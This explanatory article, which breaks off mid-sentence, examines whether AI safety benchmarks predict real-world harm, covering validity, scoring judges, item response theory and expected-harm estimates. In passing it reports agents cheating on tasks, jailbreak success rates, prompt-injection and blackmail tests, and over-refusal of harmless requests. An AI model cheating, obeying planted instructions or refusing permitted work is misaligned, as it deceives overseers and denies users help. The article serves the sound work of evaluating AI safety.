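# Do AI safety benchmarks predict real-world harm?

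## What does a safety benchmark measure, and what would it mean to validate one?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare how safely AI models behave. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the items are short written requests, many of them for things a model ought not to supply, such as a fraudulent email or instructions for a weapon. A typical result is a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Another is an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts (requests reworded or disguised to get past a model's training) that produce a response the scorer marks as harmful.

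Benchmark scores now matter well outside research. AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that companies routinely cite benchmark results in these cards to show that a model resists harmful requests. Independent auditors use such results when advising whether to release a model, and regulators use them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk and are therefore subject to heavier duties. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code of practice that accompanies the Act has developers evaluate each risk they identify, for example with benchmarks.

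China has gone further and set a pass mark in its national standard for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025 and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). At least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs must contain none of 31 listed risks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

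Relying on benchmarks in these ways assumes that a better score goes with less harm to people. Following a single score from the beginning shows how much that assumption involves.

### From one question to a headline number

HELM Safety is a suite, a collection of benchmarks that one team runs together on many models. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (*HELM Safety*) assembled it at Stanford from five existing datasets. It covers six categories of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The first release covered 24 models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 1.17.0, which covers 81.

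One of the five datasets, XSTest, mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Docker process. Docker is software that runs programs in separate containers, and "killing" a process means stopping it, so the right response is a line or two of technical help.

Suppose the model supplies the command. Two AI models, versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, then act as judges and mark the exchange on a five-point rubric. The item's score is the average of their marks, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one judge gives the top mark and the other gives the next mark down, and the five points are evenly spaced, the item scores 0.875. If the model had refused because the word "kill" triggered its refusal training, it would have lost marks for being unhelpful. Kaiyom and colleagues chose the judges partly for practical reasons. When they tried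 Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, it graded only 73 percent of one weak model's answers on the HarmBench dataset, because it often refused to grade harmful text.

The Docker item is one of the 450 items in the XSTest average, and the headline number is the mean of the five dataset averages. One XSTest item can therefore move the headline number by at most 1/2,250, while one of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests can move it by 1/500. These weights depend on the size of each dataset, not on how bad the harm would be.

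The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, retrieved the HELM Safety scores of several companies' models in November 2025. The models are older now, but their scores illustrate how the averaging works.

| Dataset | What the items are | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Plainly unsafe requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
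| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions on social bias | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Attempts by testers to draw out harmful behaviour | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | Unsafe requests and harmless lookalikes | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Headline mean | | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Grok-4's headline score of 0.84 is the mean of its scores on five datasets: 0.40 on HarmBench and 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97 on the others. The low HarmBench score is not visible in the mean, yet the difference on HarmBench accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5. Stewart and colleagues found that three of the five datasets are saturated, meaning that nearly all models score near the maximum. Their statistical audit also casts doubt on whether HarmBench measures any single attribute. Kaiyom and colleagues, who created the suite, wrote that it cannot designate a model as safe, and that even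 the best performers were very likely to behave unsafely in some cases.

### Three kinds of test under one name

The label "safety benchmark" covers tests with different purposes, so a score that is reassuring on one test can be irrelevant on another.

Some safety benchmarks test whether a model is capable of doing something hazardous at all, such as helping to design a weapon. Old, weak models get low scores because they lack the ability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-2, released in 2019, cannot produce the weapon designs that a modern model might. For any model, a low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out its best effort. A high score shows that the model could help, but not whether it would do so for a stranger who asked.

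Tests of the model's own conduct measure how it acts when nobody is trying to subvert it. The security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. One of the benchmarks counts how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, cheat to finish ordinary work. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. A good score means the model rarely misbehaved unprompted in the 25 scenarios Gray Swan wrote.

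Other benchmarks attack a model's safeguards to test them. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use, such as refusal training, output filters or account monitoring. Gray Swan tries jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. It reports that one attempt has a 1.4 percent chance of obtaining help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance from Gemini 4 Neon. A good score means that these particular attacks mostly failed. But the rates are per attempt, and an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, which they probably aren't, 50 of them at 1.4 percent each would give a 51 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.986⁵⁰).

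The same requests can serve either of the last two purposes. HELM Safety puts the HarmBench requests to a model directly, so it mostly tests conduct. The original evaluation wraps them in 16 attack methods and uses a different judge, according to *HarmBench*, a data page from Stanford AIMS, a university lab. When Kaiyom and colleagues reran a smaller set of models on prompts altered by an automated attack, scores fell by 25.9 percent on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 0.98 to 0.88, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.63 to 0.28.

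Several groups have concluded that a single number shouldn't represent all of this. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes assessing systemic risk with both capability triggers and safety benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*, want capability, robustness of behaviour and company disclosure reported separately.

### Three senses of "valid"

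Validating a benchmark means gathering evidence that its scores mean what people take them to mean. Nobody can observe harmfulness directly. The vocabulary of validation comes from psychological testing, which had the same difficulty with intelligence and personality. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that many model responses have no objectively correct label of "unsafe", so a scorer has to infer whether they are unsafe from signs such as actionable detail.

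A test's construct is the attribute it is meant to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects that attribute rather than something else. A model that refuses every prompt containing the word "kill" would do well on a list of requests about murder. Its score would reflect the prompts' vocabulary, as the Docker question would show, even though the score would look like a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

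More fundamentally, people disagree about the construct itself. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and gave "harmlessness" as an example of a contested concept. For example, the Chinese standard's 31 risks include incitement to subvert state power and infringement of intellectual property, neither of which is among HELM Safety's six categories. A model could therefore pass one test and fail the other with no change in its behaviour. Only 53.4 percent of the articles reviewed in *Measuring What Matters* offered any evidence of construct validity.

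Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome, in this case harm. A simple test would be to score twenty models at release and, a year later, count the frauds people had committed with each, adjusting for the number of users. If the higher-scoring models were used for fewer frauds, and no other difference between the models or their users explained it, the score would have some predictive validity for fraud.

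Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble real use. A test that sends a bare model a single blunt request for a phishing email has low ecological validity if actual fraudsters spread their requests over a long conversation and call the work marketing. Realism and predictive accuracy need separate evidence, because an artificial test might still rank models correctly by real-world harm, and a realistic one might miss the feature that matters.

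Researchers disagree about whether validity belongs to a test or to the claims made from its scores. On the strict view that Stewart and colleagues adopt, a test is valid only if the construct it is meant to measure exists and variation in that construct causes the variation in scores. Salaudeen and colleagues attach validity to the claim that someone makes from the score. In their example, solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is decent evidence that a system can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The second view suits the question of harm better because it requires more support for claims that go further beyond the test. A refusal rate can be good evidence that a model declines requests like those tested, but almost no evidence that it prevents fraud.

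### The chain from score to harm

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) separates three layers of evaluation: what a system can output, what happens when people interact with it, and what it does to society at large. In the paper's example of misinformation, a test can show that a model produces falsehoods. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and whether the product labels its output, and any wider damage depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. The paper treats the layers as parallel and in no fixed order, but a forecast of harm from a benchmark score has to arrange them in a sequence of four stages: the score, the model's behaviour in use, what a person can do with it, and the resulting harm.

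An item from SimpleSafetyTests shows what each link requires. The item is a request for an email that would persuade strangers to give the sender their money. Kaiyom and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B-Chat both wrote the email.

The link from score to behaviour in use holds if the models also comply when real users ask in their own words, through a product that may have its own filters. Records of actual use could show whether they do. The link from behaviour to what a person can do holds only to the extent that a fraudster does better with the model's email than without it, since begging letters are already easy to find on the internet. An experiment with human participants, known as an uplift study, can measure that difference. The link from what a person can do to harm depends on whether the fraud gets past spam filters, banks and the recipients' own judgement. The evidence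 for it would be money that people lost and would otherwise have kept.

Moderate evidence for each link in the chain can still leave weak evidence for the whole. Suppose that scores correlate with behaviour in use at 0.6, and that behaviour in use correlates with what people can do at 0.6. The correlation between scores and what people can do could then lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1, including zero, and this example leaves out the further link to harm. Each link therefore needs its own evidence, and a claim about the whole chain ideally needs a direct check of scores against harm.

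Almost all existing benchmarks sit at the near end of this chain. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them (81 percent) test only predefined risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 search for new instances of risks that researchers already understand, and only the remaining seven go further. A high score on most of these tests therefore gives no information about failures that their designers did not think of. The review also found that 143 benchmarks (68 percent) rely on isolated exchanges of one request and one response. This weakens the link to behaviour in use, where conversations continue over several turns and people rephrase their requests.

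Most of the benchmarks do not measure how severe a model's failures are. In 166 of them (79 percent), the main or only result is a pass/fail rate. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. On a pass/fail count, a model that fails on ten insults does worse than one that fails on a single recipe for poison. A raw rate also does not reflect how often real users make each kind of request, which Yu and colleagues propose to correct for. They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their exact counts as indicative, but the majorities are large enough that a fair number of coding errors would not reverse them.

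Fixed items and simple scoring let anyone run the same test on two models and compare the results, while an open-ended search for unknown failures loses much of that comparability. But these tests measure harm only indirectly. Yu and colleagues call the typical safety score a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because a set of prompts stands in for an abstract idea of safety, and a number then stands in for the model's responses to those prompts. In their example, a toxicity score falls by about half, from 0.48 to 0.23. Nobody has calibrated that scale against harm, so users' exposure to harm may have halved or barely changed.

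## Do safety benchmarks measure one stable property?

Predicting harm from a benchmark score first assumes that a higher score means the model has more of some attribute, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and that the model keeps this attribute after the test. If a score combines several tendencies, two models with the same score can behave quite differently in use. A score that changes with the judge marking the answers also partly reflects how that judge marks.

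If models differ only in a single tendency to refuse, and items only in how hard they are to refuse, a model that refuses the hard items should also refuse nearly all of the easy ones. Its results on some items should also predict its results on the rest. But if some models refuse weapons questions and reproduce copyrighted books, while others do the reverse, no single ordering of the items by difficulty will fit both groups.

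### Testing for a single attribute

Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, turns this idea into a formula. In its commonest version, the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's level of the attribute, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates models above that difficulty from models below it. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that even relatively safe models tend to respond unsafely to a difficult safety item. When θ equals b, the model has a 50 percent chance of passing. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88 percent of the time and a model one unit below it passes 12 percent of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 percent, so the item gives much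 less information about θ. Software estimates all three quantities from the table of passes and failures. To test whether the items measure several attributes, researchers give each model several values of θ and check whether the predictions improve.

Stewart and colleagues ran this test on HarmBench, the only plausible candidate in HELM Safety. The three other datasets of harmful requests are saturated, with pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. HarmBench's was 0.67, counting a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top mark. The analysis covered 81 models and 398 items. Stewart and colleagues repeatedly hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version of the formula to the rest, and scored its predictions of the hidden results by log-loss. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and guessing 50 percent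 every time scores 0.693.

| Version of the formula | Log-loss on hidden results | Typical probability given to the actual result (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute | 0.470 | 63% |
| One attribute, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten unnamed attributes | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three attributes, one per kind of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven attributes, one per area of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

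The 0.470 result makes the case against a single attribute look stronger than it is. A simpler one-attribute version, which gives every item the same discrimination, scored 0.330, so the 0.470 is probably due partly to fitting too many quantities to too few models. The drop from 0.322 to 0.258 is fairer evidence, and it appeared in all five random splits of the data.

The three named attributes correspond to direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The first two correlate at 0.785, but copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that memorised less could therefore score better on the copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench.

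Without the copyright items, two attributes still predicted better than one in every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. Stewart and colleagues do not take this as proof of two distinct attributes. A single tendency to refuse therefore comes fairly close to explaining the results for the requests most likely to hurt somebody, though it fails to explain them for the benchmark as a whole.

A second check compared developers. If only one attribute matters, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same θ should be equally likely to pass any item. Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by θ and compared the two developers' pass rates within each band. The rates differed by more than chance would explain on 13 of the 398 items. When the researchers matched the models separately on each kind of request, only one such item remained.

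The check can't establish that the differences came from lumping the three kinds of request together, because the narrower θ values come from the same items that are under test. If one developer had trained its models to be stricter about copyright, matching models on their copyright results would hide the difference. The groups are also small, and models from one company share training methods, so they are not independent data points. The check also doesn't show which models are safer overall, because it compares only models with similar θ. Closed models averaged 0.776 on HarmBench and open ones 0.507, yet the check flagged no items when comparing those two groups.

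### Mixing opposite behaviours

Two other audits reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether safety has one dimension. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks and looked for shared attributes in the results of the 134 models with complete enough data. One attribute explained 47 percent of the variation between models, and three explained 77 percent. They called the three attributes "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm", though their criteria did not settle whether the right number was two or three.

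Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, concluded that refusal is mainly one-dimensional. They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages. The leading dimension accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the next, above their rule-of-thumb threshold of 3. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was a borderline 3.31. Many of the configurations were the same model run with different randomness settings, so the sample was less varied than 61 different models would be.

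The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of test items. MultiJail contains only harmful requests. The larger suite also includes OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard (a correlation between −0.67 and −0.77), and a model that refused every request would get full marks on HarmBench and zero on OR-Bench-Hard. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly models refused. So a general tendency to refuse harmful requests may well exist, but averaging refusal scores with scores for other behaviours obscures it.

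### The same answers under different judges

Even a real tendency to refuse can yield an unstable score if scorers disagree about which answers are unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured this disagreement by separating the prompts in five benchmarks from their scorers, each of which consists of a judge model, a rubric and a threshold. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same answers, which gave 25 combinations of prompts and scorer. Any difference between scorers on one set of prompts therefore came from the scoring.

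The scorers disagreed most on prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. Its own scorer rated 97 percent of the answers unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer rated about 12 percent of the same answers unsafe. The other three scorers fell between 29 and 45 percent. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details. JailbreakBench's definition is probably better for forecasting harm, since a vague answer is of little use to a criminal.

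Across the whole study, a model's unsafe rate varied more when the scorer changed (median standard deviation 0.155) than when the prompts changed (0.099). The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive rather than conclusive. Many of the answers that scorers disagreed on were borderline. For example, when a prompt asked how surveillance cameras could be used to obtain private information, some scorers penalised any substantive explanation, while others penalised only step-by-step instructions.

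Comparisons between judge models show the same spread. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) measured agreement among seven judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. One pair scored 0.668 and another only 0.033.

Comparisons with human marking also give mixed results on the judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that on adversarial tests the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human markers on 93 to 97 percent of 300 responses, with a kappa of at least 0.80. Two of the paper's own authors did the marking, which may have raised agreement, but the material being judged probably explains more of the difference. Attacks can produce strange, half-compliant text unlike anything the judge's designers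 checked it on. Accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise violent content better than unsafe financial advice.

These errors can bias results as well as add noise. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges overestimated how often attacks succeeded, so an attack can look powerful because the judge misclassifies its output. The choice of scorer can also reverse a conclusion. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calculated that replacing a judge model with a simple keyword detector of refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras also gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, each with its usual scoring method. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, models scored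 19.6 percentage points higher on the open-ended version. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that running the same hosted models again changed the marks on a median of 25 percent of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.8 percent on a benchmark with a more consistent judge.

### Do benchmarks agree about particular harms?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also asked whether different benchmarks agree about the same kind of harm. They used the multitrait-multimethod test, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959, with categories of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. Suppose two benchmarks each rank models by how often they help with fraud. If both measure a specific willingness to help with fraud, their fraud rankings should resemble each other more than either resembles the same benchmark's malware ranking. If they don't, the rankings depend more on the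 choice of benchmark than on the kind of harm.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
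| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The numbers are average rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Four of the ten categories pass because the first number exceeds the second, but with 13 models, their margins of 0.003 to 0.029 are too small to mean much. Three others fail by equally small margins. It is more sensible to treat these seven as ties and the remaining three, privacy, political campaigning and hate, as clear failures, where a model's rank depends heavily on whose benchmark is used.

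High correlations in both columns suggest that models which help with fraud also tend to help with malware, which fits with a single general tendency to refuse. The choice of models may exaggerate this pattern. Three of the 13 were "abliterated", or altered to stop them refusing, and a few models that comply with nearly everything will raise every correlation in the table.

### Safety scores and general capability

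A benchmark might also consistently measure one property, but not the one it is named for. Ren, Basart and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks largely measure how capable a model is. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated the models' ranks on that score with their ranks on each safety benchmark. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

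| Safety benchmark (higher score = safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench (answers that people prefer) | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | −0.37 |
| HarmBench under three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for weapons) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

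A score that correlates with capability can still be relevant to harm. A model that repeats fewer medical myths may mislead fewer patients, even if general capability made it more accurate. But capability also brings hazards. The models that did best on TruthfulQA also tended to have the most knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so a developer could report a rising truthfulness score while the potential for misuse also rose.

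The charge that safety benchmarks measure capability also doesn't apply to jailbreak tests, which are central to this subject. In these data, resistance to jailbreaks fell slightly as capability rose, so a good HarmBench score under attack was not just a measure of capability. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationship may have changed since.

In the more recent *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, models read records of what an agent did and judge whether the behaviour was unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct (precision). A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and, because 52.7 percent of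 the records are unsafe, a precision of 0.527. Its F1 is then 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.690.

On R-Judge, a program that labels every record unsafe gets a higher F1 score than five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97 percent of the harmless records, yet its F1 score was 0.702, barely above the program's. Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test also depends on the metric. F1 correlates at 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model clears correlates at only 0.16.

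The agent benchmarks ranked models differently too. Of the 18 models with results on three of these benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful multi-step tasks. It came second to last on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the material it reads, and last at recognizing harmless records as safe on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) also found diverging rankings on four benchmarks. Of the 40 benchmarks it catalogued, 24 measure safety without checking whether the agent still does useful work, so an agent that did nothing would presumably do well on many of them.

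Wang and colleagues did find substantial agreement between one pair of tests. After they adjusted for scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. The estimate comes from 19 models and has a 95 percent interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result is evidence that this tendency carries over from chat to agent tasks, but not evidence of safety in general. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only 0.13, although 19 models are too few to reliably detect correlations below about 0.6.

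The same study shows that results from a small set of models can be misleading. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, so the crossed design's results, which come from 13 models, also warrant caution.

### Ranking without a single attribute

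A score can be useful even if it combines several properties. Credit scores combine payment history, debts and the age of accounts, and lenders care only whether the total forecasts default. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes. On this view, the audits above show that a composite score is weak evidence about any particular behaviour, but they don't show whether it forecasts harm.

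The reply is sound, but it shifts the burden of proof. Lenders can choose the weights in a credit score by checking them against defaults. The weights in an average of safety benchmarks usually depend on which datasets the designers happened to include, and two similar datasets count the same thing twice.

For a combined score to be coherent, its components also have to reward the same behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 25 well-chosen items could reproduce a model ranking based on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that all three benchmarks rewarded refusal, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed composite is more coherent, but it rewards refusing harmless questions, which few people would call safer. Any combined score contains a judgement about how to weigh answering harmful requests against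 refusing harmless ones.

Models might rank differently on existing composite safety scores if those scores used other benchmarks. Gringras tested six leading models on four benchmarks and estimated the reliability of the average score at 0.251, on a scale where 1 means that the differences between models are entirely dependable. The 95 percent interval ran from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to support a decision about releasing a model.

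Rankings are steadier at the top and bottom than in the middle. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, Gemma-2-9B-IT stayed among the three safest of the 13 models under every combination of prompts and scorer they compared, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved a good deal, including one adapted for finance that shifted by nine places. A benchmark can therefore identify a model that has lost its refusal training, but it is much less useful to a company choosing between two ordinary models with similar scores.

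## How much harm does a refusal prevent?

Even a benchmark that measured a model's refusal rate without error would not measure how much harm the refusals prevent. A refusal prevents harm if the answer would have worked, the user would have acted on it, and the user couldn't get equally good help elsewhere. The harm prevented therefore varies widely, from almost none when the information is in standard chemistry textbooks to what could be a great deal when the request comes from a capable attacker.

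### From a refusal rate to expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm that a given number of requests would cause. Each category of request contributes the product of the six quantities below, and the total is the sum across categories.

Expected harm = Σ N × p × (1 − r) × u × d × s

| Symbol | Quantity | Possible source of an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of requests the model receives | The company's usage records |
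| p | Prevalence, the share of requests that seek this kind of harm | Logs of real conversations |
| r | Refusal rate for the category | Safety benchmarks |
| u | Chance that an answer is correct and usable | Expert review of answers |
| d | Added chance of harm over the user's next-best source | Uplift studies, in part |
| s | Severity of the harm if it happens | Records of past losses and injuries |

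Safety benchmarks estimate only r, the refusal rate. One refusal prevents u × d × s of harm on average, and the refusal rate contains no information about u, d or s. Researchers also dispute how to measure d, the marginal risk.

Expected harm is proportional to 1 − r, the share of requests the model doesn't refuse, so raising a refusal rate from 98 to 99 percent halves the harm in that category, just as raising it from 60 to 80 percent does. The quantities being multiplied must also describe the same requests. If the people who get past refusals are the ones most able to use the answers, multiplying the averages underestimates the harm.

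The following example uses two categories that differ only in prevalence and severity. One request in 1,000 belongs to category X, and each answered request does 1 unit of harm. One request in 1,000,000 belongs to category Y, and each answered request does 10,000 units. Model A refuses 99 percent of X and 80 percent of Y, while model B refuses 80 percent of X and 98 percent of Y. With u and d set to 1, a million requests produce these results:

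| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| X requests answered | 10 | 200 |
| Harm from X | 10 | 200 |
| Y requests answered | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Harm from Y | 2,000 | 200 |
| Total expected harm | 2,010 | 400 |

Model A has a higher average refusal rate than model B but about five times the expected harm. Nearly all of that harm comes from the Y requests it answers, which make up about one in five million of all requests. Counting answered harmful requests while ignoring severity would be even more misleading, because model A answers about a twentieth as many as model B.

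Real models refuse unevenly in this way. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 risky biology prompts. The four models that refused most often, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, declined 94 to 96 percent of them. But a single topic in the benchmark's highest-risk tier accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the prompts these four models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. The researchers withhold the topic's name for safety. How much harm these models' refusals prevent depends heavily on how dangerous that topic is.

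The number of requests can also affect total harm more than differences in behaviour do. Yu and colleagues tested how well chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios, which measures answer quality more than refusal. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate is based on assumed usage figures and is not a count of teenagers who came to harm.

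### How common and how severe

Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the prevalence of harmful requests, p, by the fraction of them that a model answers, 1 − r. This gives the share of all requests that are harmful and get an answer. They took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. Their main table applies the method to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024.

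| Category | Prevalence | Printed result | Recalculated from the main table | Recalculated with the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |

The printed results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the formula. The paper's appendix gives refusal rates of 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content, so the main table evidently has both the refusal rates and the results swapped between those two rows. With the correct rates, the model would answer about 11,500 sexual requests and 1,200 violent ones per million. Even after this correction, refusal rates between 0.81 and 0.98 correspond to frequencies that differ about a thousandfold.

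Yu and colleagues write that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the ranking by total can change. Claude 3 Opus has a slightly higher average refusal rate across the four categories than the small version of Llama 3 (0.85 against 0.83), yet by the same formula it would answer about 20,000 of these requests per million, compared with about 13,700 for the Llama model. Sexual content accounts for the entire difference, and much of it is probably fiction that hurts nobody.

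The adjustment therefore estimates how often a model answers, not how much harm follows. It leaves out the severity of the harm, the quality of the answer and the user's alternatives. It also assumes that models refuse real requests as often as they refuse benchmark prompts, and that WildChat's users resemble other users. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and offer the figures as an illustration.

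Estimates for the rarest and worst requests are much rougher. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an accidental test of how common they are. For eleven months, about 50,000 contractors used Claude models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. A later automated search of their conversations flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

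If the 133 million exchanges were independent, finding no cases would put the true rate below about 1 in 44 million, with 95 percent confidence. But they weren't independent, because each contractor produced thousands of them on average. People doing paid tasks also differ from the public, and the search could have missed cases. If the true prevalence could be a hundred times higher or lower, the expected harm could be too.

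Severity is easiest to estimate for financial losses. Yu and colleagues worked out the annual copyright liability of a platform that runs GPT-4 Turbo and handles about 3.65 million queries. They multiplied the queries by four quantities:

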